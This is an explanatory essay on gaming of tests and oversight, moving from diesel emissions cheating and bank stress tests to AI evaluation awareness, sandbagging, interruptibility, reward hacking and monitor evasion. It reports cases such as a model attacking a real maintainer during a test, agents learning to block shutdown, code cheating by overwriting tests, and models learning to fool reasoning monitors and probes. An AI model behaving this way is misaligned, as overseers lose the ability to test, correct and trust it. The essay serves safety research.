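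The laboratory test did not expose any of this. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions in use, and DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits their results with prompting the official investigation. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil cases, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement, but even penalties of that size deter only companies that think they might be caught.

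European regulators responded by adding a road test, in which portable instruments measure the exhaust while the car drives in ordinary conditions. It took effect for newly approved models in September 2017. Most diesel cars built to the two preceding standards, not only Volkswagens, emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory limit allowed, according to *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (2020).

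TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) uses roadside measurements of passing cars taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023. Emissions from new diesels had risen for a long time even as the limits tightened. They met the limits only after the road test was introduced, and are now almost as low as those of petrol cars. The road test may not be the only cause, since the scandal also brought prosecutions and public attention. But the roadside readings are good evidence that the improvement was real, because they played no part in approving the cars and manufacturers had little reason to design for them.

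Manufacturers know the road test procedure and can prepare for it, but the test is harder to cheat because it is so similar to ordinary driving that software would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Should banks know how regulators will test them?

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much capital each large US bank would have left after a severe imaginary recession, and the result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's models turn the recession scenario into losses on each bank's assets. Until 2018 the public got only a broad description of those models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 the Federal Reserve gave more detail on some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal the models completely.

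Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed whether a regulator should keep its stress test model secret from banks. In their theory, banks game a model they can see, but if they can't see it, they may avoid lending that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

In a made-up example of the trade-off, a bank is considering ten kinds of loan, five valuable to the economy and five too risky. The regulator's model passes all the valuable kinds and, by mistake, two of the risky ones. The bank earns 1 on each kind it offers that passes and loses 4 on each that fails. If it has no idea which will pass, each kind has a 70% chance of passing and an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the bank makes no loans. If it can see the model, it makes all seven kinds that pass, including the two risky ones.

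| Policy | Valuable kinds of loan made | Risky kinds of loan made |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model | 0 | 0 |
| Published model | 5 | 2 |
| Secret model, easier test that passes nine kinds | 5 | 5 |
| Published only for the five valuable kinds | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, the chance of passing is 90%, so each kind is worth 0.5 and the bank makes them all, including the one that will fail. The last row does best, but it requires the regulator to know which parts of its model it can trust. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem of too little lending, as it does here, but that some disclosure may still be better if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a bank's capital shortfall does little damage.

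### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its stress-test models and the scenarios for the next test. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the plan. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) predicts that banks will buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate. He also expects more window dressing, and hedges that reduce losses in the test but that banks could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks buy the same assets, the whole system becomes more exposed to an error in one set of models.

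Barr also worries that repeated consultation could push capital requirements steadily down, because banks will use their comments to object wherever a model makes them hold more capital and stay quiet wherever it underestimates a risk. A revised model for bank revenue will rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic, as German banks did with default risk.

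The plan also changed the models, which is a separate issue from gaming. Barr says the new credit, market and operational risk models would have projected about $115 billion more capital after the hypothetical recession. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubts the offset will last. Anyone comparing bank capital before and after disclosure will have to separate the effect of the new models from the effect of publishing them.

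The Board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again dissenting. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Board will ask for comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to a Chinese news report on the vote (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Board expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with no material change in their overall level.

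It is too early to know whether his predictions about gaming are right, because banks have seen the models but their stress buffers don't yet depend on them. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep each bank's existing stress buffer, the extra capital the test requires, until 2027 so that it could first use comments to improve the models.

### What secrecy costs

Part of the argument for publication is fair notice, since a bank that has to raise billions in capital may reasonably want to know how the regulator reached the figure. Several business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that its opaque framework broke the law on how US agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*.

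Secrecy also weakens accountability, because outsiders can't point out mistakes in a model they can't see. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, said that public feedback would give the Board "the opportunity to correct any deficiencies" in its models. Even self-serving comments from banks can help, since a bank that wants lower capital requirements will point out real errors that raise them, though someone else has to look for errors that lower them.

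Banks can also gradually work out a secret model. Each bank gets a result every year, knows what it owned at the time and can hire statisticians to work backwards. The banks best able to do this gain an advantage over the rest, so a partly leaked model may be less fair than a published one. Still, a regulator can publish a secret model later, whereas, as Barr points out, it can't take back a published model without replacing it with a substantially different one.

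Secrecy makes banks more cautious, and people disagree about whether this is bad. Leitner and Williams consider it a drawback because banks pass up useful lending. Barr considers some of it a benefit because banks that can't predict the test hold more capital than the rules require. He expects them to cut this extra capital once the test becomes routine. Whether banks are too cautious depends on how the harm from a bank failure compares with the benefit of the loans they didn't make.

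### When a vague bonus works better than a clear one

Employers face the same choice when they set pay. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who has two tasks and knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. The employer can announce how much each task counts towards a bonus or leave the worker unsure.

A worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and produces 10% more per hour on the first. If both tasks count equally toward pay, the worker spends all ten hours on the first. Suppose the employer instead announces that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which task counts, at double the rate. A worker who cares only about average pay still spends all ten hours on the first task. A worker who dislikes risk, with satisfaction equal to the square root of pay, divides the time almost evenly, with about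 5.2 hours on the first task and 4.8 on the second.

Opacity therefore makes effort more balanced, but the worker bears more risk for the same total effort and may want higher pay. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, opacity is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker only slightly prefers one to the other, and the worker is strongly averse to risk. Accurate measurement of performance also favours opacity.

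Policy-gradient training follows average reward, so a developer who randomly changes which quality the score measures should not expect the model to hedge by working on all of them, as a risk-averse employee would. The training has to discourage neglect in some other way, such as by taking away more reward when the score happens to measure a neglected quality.

### How good does a model have to be at spotting tests?

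A developer who hides when it is testing relies on the model's uncertainty about each task. Imagine that half of a deployed model's tasks are tests. Misconduct gains the model 1 in real use and costs it 5 in a test, perhaps because the developer would withdraw or retrain it. If q is the chance, as the model sees it, that a given task is a test, misconduct is worth on average

(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q,

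so the model is deterred as long as q is at least 1/6. With half of the tasks being tests and no way to tell them apart, q is one half and the model behaves.

But if the model can classify tasks as real or tests with 90% accuracy, it mistakes 10% of the tests for real tasks and correctly identifies 90% of the real ones. Among the tasks that look real, the share of tests is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1.

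That is below 1/6, and misconduct on those tasks now earns 0.4 on average. The model misbehaves on 90% of its real tasks but only 10% of its tests, so the developer's figures make it look nine times safer than it is.

| Accuracy at spotting tests | Chance that a real-looking task is a test | Share of tests needed to deter | Or cost of being caught needed, with half of tasks as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
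| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 17% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 95% | 99 |

The model's behaviour changes suddenly as it gets better at telling tests from real tasks. At 80% accuracy it never misbehaves, but above 83% it misbehaves whenever a task looks real. A developer could see perfect results for one model and release a slightly more perceptive successor without realising that the same tests no longer deter it. At high accuracy, running more tests would solve the problem only if nearly all of the model's tasks were fake.

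### What evaluation awareness looks like in practice

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Gemini's score is more useful as a floor than as a current estimate.

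Recognising a test changes what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For the o3 model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert behaviour. So at least some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

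The same difficulty affects the newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with the previous version. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers often look for evaluation awareness in that reasoning, so a model that reveals less there could seem less aware than it is.

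A model that believes a situation is fake could also behave worse, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. A July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute offers some evidence on this. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Not knowing who the target was therefore doesn't seem to explain the attacks, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

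Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. They may be safer, better at spotting the test, or both, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone. Researchers could investigate this by making the scenario more realistic and seeing whether attacks become more common.

### Tests the model cannot remember

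Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a developer can learn from tests when it cannot punish the model and can only decide whether to deploy it. The developer doesn't know whether the model is aligned, meaning it always prefers the good action, or misaligned. If a misaligned model can tell tests from real use, it behaves well until deployment, so the tests don't help the developer distinguish it from an aligned one.

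In this setup, the developer makes every test look the same as the real task and erases the model's memory after each one. A person would rarely face these conditions, but a developer can easily arrange them for software by running many copies from the same starting point. The model's strategy can depend on how the testing works but not on which stage it has reached, so the model has to choose a single probability of behaving well, γ, for every stage.

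For a misaligned model, taking the bad action in deployment is worth R, taking the good action there is worth −1 and not being deployed is worth 0. If the developer runs N tests and deploys only a model that passes them all, its average payoff is

γᴺ[(1 − γ)R − γ].

Always behaving well gives it −1, and always behaving badly means that it is never deployed. The best choice lies in between, at

γ = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

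With R equal to 1, the results look like this.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned model behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make a model behave better in each one, since any single task is more likely to be a test. But the developer also sees more attempts, and this effect is stronger, so more testing catches more misaligned models. Chen and colleagues call this screening. A misaligned model that passes the tests will still sometimes behave well after deployment because it can't reliably tell whether testing has ended, an effect they call discipline.

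Discipline can sometimes make a misaligned model worth using. Suppose the developer gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. If G is 1 and R is 4, the developer breaks even when the model behaves well half of the time, while the model will behave well up to 80% of the time in exchange for deployment. A developer who accepts a share of good results just under 80% can get nearly that much good behaviour, worth about 0.6 per task. Where a single bad action could be disastrous, G is tiny relative to the loss, and the developer should only screen.

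Settling for discipline also requires a binding promise, because once a developer is willing to deploy a model it knows to be misaligned, the model has no reason to keep behaving well in the tests. Screening doesn't need a promise, because a developer who has seen a bad action is better off rejecting the model anyway.

### When the model gets a hint

Tests rarely match real use perfectly, and Chen and colleagues allow for hints about whether the model is being tested. They prove that screening still works, given enough tests, as long as every hint the model could see in deployment also appears in tests at some minimum rate. A misaligned model must misbehave after at least one hint, or it would gain nothing from deployment, and that hint will eventually appear in a test.

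This makes screening much more robust than deterrence. The model with 90% accuracy was no longer deterred, but it still misbehaved in the 10% of tests that looked real. A developer who ran ten tests would have a 65% chance of catching it, and one who ran 50 would have a more than 99% chance.

The number of tests needed can become very large, however. If a cue that a task is real appears in only 1% of tests, and the model misbehaves only when it sees the cue, the developer needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If the cue appears in one test in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000. If the cue never appears in tests, no number of tests will catch the model. Steering wheel movement was a cue of this kind in the Volkswagen case, since a car has to steer on the road but not on rollers.

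The theory also assumes that the model does just one real task. A deployed model may do millions, and it could wait for a rare opportunity to misbehave. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, even if it can't distinguish them from real use. Screening before deployment therefore detects common misconduct better than rare misconduct.

A developer who can't erase the model's memory could choose the number of tests at random. A model that remembers three tests would still not know whether the fourth task was real. In theory this works as well as erasing memory, but only if the developer makes a binding promise to run the number of tests drawn. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, it has to deploy the model without testing one time in a hundred, and a cautious developer would want to break the promise then. Chen and colleagues prove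 that without a binding promise, such tests are no better than relying on the developer's initial opinion of the model.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Models can also cheat on tests of their abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the fact that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A model that programs well, for example, can write a bad program on purpose. The paper treats both a model's goals and its abilities as unknown, and analyzes what a developer can achieve by setting rules that depend on how the model performs.

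In one application, the developer uses an evaluation to decide what the model may do. The answer depends on whether more capable models tend to be better or worse aligned. For example, the agent could be weak or strong, and either type wants permission to spend as much as possible without approval.

| | Limit the developer wants for the weak agent | Limit the developer wants for the strong agent | What the strong agent does |
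|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent is better aligned | $100 | $1,000 | Shows its ability |
| Strong agent is worse aligned | $100 | $20 | Hides its ability and gets $100 |

In the first row, the evaluation works perfectly because the strong agent earns a higher limit by doing well and the weak one can't imitate it. In the second row, doing well leads to a lower limit, so the strong agent does badly on purpose. The developer then can't tell the two apart and has to set the same limit for both. Bergemann and colleagues prove versions of both results for cases where ability and alignment vary together along a single scale. The developer does as well as if it knew everything about the model when more capable models are less biased, but the evaluation is futile when they are more biased.

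Many safety evaluations resemble the second row. For example, a developer tests whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack and imposes more restrictions if it can. A model disposed to avoid restrictions would have an incentive to fail. A test that grants permissions for showing a useful skill doesn't create this incentive, so developers can trust its results more. Whether a given model responds to these incentives has to be tested, and the framework doesn't estimate how common such responses are.

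In the example, the developer can only set spending limits, but the wider framework also lets it offer rewards. With several agents, it can reward each one for accurate reports about the others. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough, the developer could in theory produce any outcome it wants. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because their rewards need not cost money and have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark, since the developer would need to know in detail what the agents believe about each other.

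## Can an intervention be hidden from the training process itself?

A model can learn from a check it never detects, as long as the check changes its average reward. To keep an intervention out of training, the developer therefore has to control both what the model can see and how the intervention affects the rewards, the choice of attempts to train on, and the choice of finished model to keep.

### Interrupting a robot without teaching it anything

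*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job.

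A robot with more options could learn something worse. Besides carrying boxes (route A) and sorting them (route B), it might also have a route C, on which it first blocks the operator's shutdown signal. Blocking the signal takes some time, so the reward for route C is 0.9. The developer can train on every episode (a complete attempt at the task) or discard those the operator interrupted.

| Route | Average reward, all episodes | Average reward, interrupted episodes discarded |
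|---|---|---|
| A: carry boxes, interrupted half the time | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B: sort boxes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C: block the signal, then carry boxes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the robot learns from all episodes, it comes to prefer C and so learns to resist the operator. Discarding the interrupted episodes makes it prefer A instead. It then has no reason to block the signal, which would only lower its reward by 0.1, but it has no reason to avoid A either.

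Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This property is ideal when the interrupted behavior is good work that sometimes needs a rescue, but much less useful when the behavior is misconduct. Suppose a developer blocks every attempt by a model to send private data outside the company, and leaves the blocked attempts out of training. The block prevents leaks, but the model remains as likely to try as before, and it will succeed if it is later deployed without the block.

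Discarding episodes works in this example because the rain is unrelated to the robot's performance. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, describes a case where it fails. In a simplified version, a safe option gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one gives 2/3 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1/3. If the operator interrupts every failure and the developer deletes those episodes, only the successes remain, and the risky option seems to average 2/3. The agent switches to it, and the operator has to interrupt it more often. Overseers usually step in because something is going wrong, so this bias is a serious problem for the method.

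### Why some algorithms ignore interruptions

Some algorithms can ignore interruptions without deleting anything. They estimate what each action is worth in each situation, including the rewards likely to follow. Whether they respond to an interruption depends on how they estimate those later rewards.

In the warehouse, going outside earns nothing by itself. At the next step, the robot either carries a box and earns 1 or has to shut down and earns 0. The Q-learning algorithm values going outside by the best action available next, which is carrying a box, so its estimate is 1 however often it rains. The Sarsa algorithm uses the action that came next, so its estimate averages 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

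Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, which here includes the interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent still tries every action often enough. They also produce a safely interruptible version of Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in its calculation with one the agent's own policy would have chosen.

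The result also depends on what the developer records. Q-learning ignores the rain because the record shows that the robot shut down. If the record showed that the robot had tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would lower its estimate for carrying boxes.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the more general case in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. It finds that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it responds to interventions. The modified Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it ignores interventions just as Q-learning does. An algorithm's response depends on the objective it satisfies once it has finished learning. A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward will respond to any intervention that affects that total.

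In one of their experiments, a supervisor tests an agent in simulation. The agent can choose a simulated task, where honest work earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1, or a real task, where honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

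| Algorithm | Task chosen | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in the real task | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits, but supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm's 100 training runs all produced the same policy. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favour those with higher total reward, learned to work honestly in simulation and cheat in reality. Ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid the task that the supervisor checked. Q-learning never adapted, and the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning's behaviour is arguably preferable, even though it earns the least reward, because it makes the flaw in the scoring obvious.

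However, an algorithm that ignores interference from an overseer may also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, and the ones that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

Training a language model by policy gradient is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, because it optimizes the average reward for the whole answer. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. The proofs for Q-learning also assume that the agent can try every action in every situation many times, which is impossible when the situation is a page of text.

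### Discarding the answers a monitor flags

Developers can still try to hide an intervention from a language model's training by screening, which means dropping any answer a monitor flags. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared screening with penalties in an early version of the programming environment that Wong and colleagues later used. In this environment, a model can cheat by replacing the function that tests its code. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of problems. With a monitor that was always right, penalties cut this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%.

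The remaining 0.9% surprised the researchers, since no flagged answer had contributed to training. Some programs solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The monitor did not flag these because the code worked, so training reinforced replacing the function, which then led to some outright cheating.

Screening is much weaker when the monitor misses things. In the earlier programming example, the shortcut earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6 on average. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of shortcuts and never flags honest work. While the shortcut is still rare, the gap between the two rewards in the training formula is replaced by these figures:

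| What the developer does with caught shortcuts | Push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.40 |
| Discards them | +0.04 |
| Gives them a reward of zero | −0.50 |

Discarding slows the spread of the shortcut to a tenth of its original speed but doesn't reverse it, because missed shortcuts still earn the full reward and caught ones carry no penalty. When the researchers deliberately made the monitor less accurate, penalties again reduced cheating more than screening did, but they also damaged the model's programming ability more, probably because the monitor was penalizing honest answers too.

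Stronger signals have another drawback. Wong and colleagues found that monitors suppress cheating better when they pass more information into training, but models also learn to evade them more often. When a judge model issued penalties, 29% of cheating answers added an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without monitoring. The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheating in answers with such explanations.

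They also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The model first adopted forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. A probe trained on examples of this cheat suppressed it, but in new training runs the probe's scores still drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor can therefore deter cheating even as its scores become less reliable.

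### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer who wants a measurement that training has not distorted needs a held-out measure, one used neither to train models nor to choose between them. It is difficult to avoid using a measure to choose between models, because developers want to act on what they measure, and if a model fails a safety test, they will usually train another.

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that this is far less harmful than training on the test. He imagines a developer with a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. In his example, 90% of aligned models pass a test and 90% of misaligned ones fail it, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes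 has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, nearly all of them will pass, and a model that passes probably still has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

The 50% doesn't depend on how many models the developer rejects first, because each new model is an independent draw from the same list. If a second test were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned. If the second test made all the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 50%.

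MacDermott accepts that the numbers could be far worse. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. Readers also pointed out that the methods on a real list are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since they may all fail for the same reason if alignment is hard.

Choosing the highest score is riskier than accepting the first model that passes, since a model that fools the test may score better than any honest one. But there is a limit to how much selection a single choice can apply. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that picking the best of n answers from a language model shifts the distribution of answers by at most

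ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. A nat is a unit of information, and the shift measures how much the chosen answers differ, as a group, from what the model usually produces. The same arithmetic applies to training runs that differ only by chance. Picking the best of 10 runs is a selection pressure of at most ln 10 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats.

Picking the best of 10 candidates can make any kind of model at most 10 times as common among the chosen models as among the candidates. The figures in the last column below hold if 1% of runs produce a model that fools the measure and such a model always gets the top score.

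| Runs compared | Most selection pressure, in nats | Chance of choosing a model that fools the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | Over 99.9% |

For comparison, training on the reward in *Steering RL Training* raised the combined rate of cheating and attempted cheating from 0.09% of answers to more than 90%, about a thousandfold. Choosing one of 10 runs has a much weaker effect, but it is still a leak, and repeated choices add up. If a developer picks the best of 10, starts the next 10 runs from the winner and does this five times, the limit rises to about 7 nats. The limit also doesn't cover a developer who studies the scores and redesigns the training to improve them, which after enough rounds in effect makes the measure part of the training.

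Measures can also leak into training by accident. Many reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Several developers try to keep it out of the reward so that it remains useful for monitoring. But Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that OpenAI found graders had been able to read the reasoning during some of its training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Anthropic had exposed reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the technical error responsible went unnoticed for a long time.

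OpenAI checked the affected models and found that their reasoning was about as easy to monitor as before. Redwood estimated that this evidence removed 80% of its additional concern about the risk of deploying them. The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it each time. That is only 15 in every million training episodes, but training is so extensive that the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. An overall score for how easy its reasoning is to monitor would hardly change if it did.

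### Does reasoning stay informative if nobody grades it?

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. The obvious response is to leave the reasoning ungraded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) compares such reasoning to private thought, which a model can use freely because it won't be punished for anything it writes there.

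That protection may not be enough. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training can put pressure on the reasoning even when the reward isn't calculated from it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested rewards that depend only on the final answer but favor the wrong behavior. They trained three open models on three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded only if its answer exceeded it. In the second, the model was supposed to judge two equally good answers fairly, but was rewarded more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model had to write a correct program, but was rewarded only if the program passed some of its tests and failed others.

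The models trained on an incorrect reward broke the stated instructions in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct one. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, yet some of the answers that followed were three times too long. Nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. They kept reasoning about the prompt, while training reinforced whatever answers earned reward.

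The monitor in this experiment saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Anyone who counted the words would have caught the problem at once, so the result doesn't mean that all monitoring would fail. The rewards were also unusually perverse. In the word-limit and programming tasks, the model got no reward for following the instruction, and in the judging task it got a smaller reward for a fair verdict than for a biased one. But the experiment shows that a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to what it has learned, even if the developer has never used that reasoning in training.

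Yan and Hewitt propose a partial remedy. They collect answers that earned different rewards, ask a language model to guess what the reward favours, and put the best guess in the prompt for further training. The models then mention the reward much more often in their reasoning, and one wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". The monitor's detection scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method leaves the faulty reward in place, so it makes the misconduct easier to see but no less likely.

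Training can also target the reasoning directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state how a hint, an extra fact or a pressure in the prompt had affected their answer. One of its three methods included a judge's assessment of the reasoning in the reward. All three generally made the reasoning easier to monitor.

Fu and colleagues also show that a common way of measuring this can overstate the result. Suppose a model gives a particular answer in 80 of 100 runs with a hint and in 40 of 100 without it. At least 40 of the 80 answers must then be due to the hint. If exactly 40 are, and a monitor flags the hint as having mattered in 48 of the 80 cases, it may have caught all 40. Or it may have flagged the 40 answers that the model would have given anyway, and caught only eight of those due to the hint. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 20%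 to 100%, and the usual score is the top of that range. In one of their tests, training raised the upper score by 12 points and lowered the more cautious one by 6, so a developer who looked only at the upper score could mistake a decline in detection for an improvement.

### Should developers train on their monitors?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to see how the model produced it. His reason is that training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them, so developers lose sight of its misconduct when they most need to see it. After such training, a clean result could mean either that the misconduct has stopped or that the tool no longer detects it.

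The case for training on a model's internal activity starts from the fact that every training signal is imperfect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internal activity. Internal activity might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew somebody was watching. A developer who doesn't use that information may train on a worse signal.

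Several experiments discussed in the same post suggest the outcome depends on the monitor. The research group FAR trained models with lie detectors in a setting where undetected lies earned more reward. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time.

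Combining different kinds of monitor may also help. Anthropic trained a model to hide security flaws in code. When a monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When a monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaw was harmless. With both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped the model hide flaws. Kaufmann and colleagues argue more generally that training on reasoning makes it less informative when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. If cheating raises the reward and admitting to it lowers the reward, the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Rewarding a model for writing its reasoning in clear English probably creates no such conflict.

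The disagreement is partly about what developers will do in practice. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argued that a developer needs a held-out detector that it has good reason to trust. He expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it teaches concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that detectors differ, and that if one kind of probe stops working, another may still work.

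*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes the middle position that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve. Whether a measure is really in reserve depends on how it fails as well as on whether the developer has trained on it. A second judge model with the same blind spots as the first is a poor check on a model trained against the first, even if the second judge has never scored an answer in training.

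Nanda therefore prefers that developers train against a fixed probe and fit a new one afterwards. The new probe will probably still work because the model has learned to evade only the old one. Refitting the probe every hundred steps would probably suppress misconduct better, but it could also make the model's internal activity hard for any probe to read. Wong and colleagues found that a fixed probe lost accuracy as the model changed, which makes it plausible that a model would learn to evade the old probe, but their results don't show how well a new probe would do on the same model.

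## Which lessons from firms apply to AI training, and which do not?

A developer can refit a probe, repeat a training run or erase an agent's memory, but a tax authority can do none of this to a company. The economics of enforcement assumes that enforcers face such limits, and that offenders own something they can lose, hear about the rules and want the same things after a fine as before it. Several of these assumptions fail for an AI model in training, and a somewhat different set fails once the model is in use.

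| Assumption about people and firms | Does it hold in training? | Does it hold in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth limits the penalty | No | No, but the model may have little to lose |
| Anyone can refuse to take part | No | Only task by task |
| A penalty changes what pays, not what the offender wants | No | Yes |
| Announcing a penalty deters | Briefly, unless the reward agrees | Sometimes |
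| A learner gets few attempts | No | Often |
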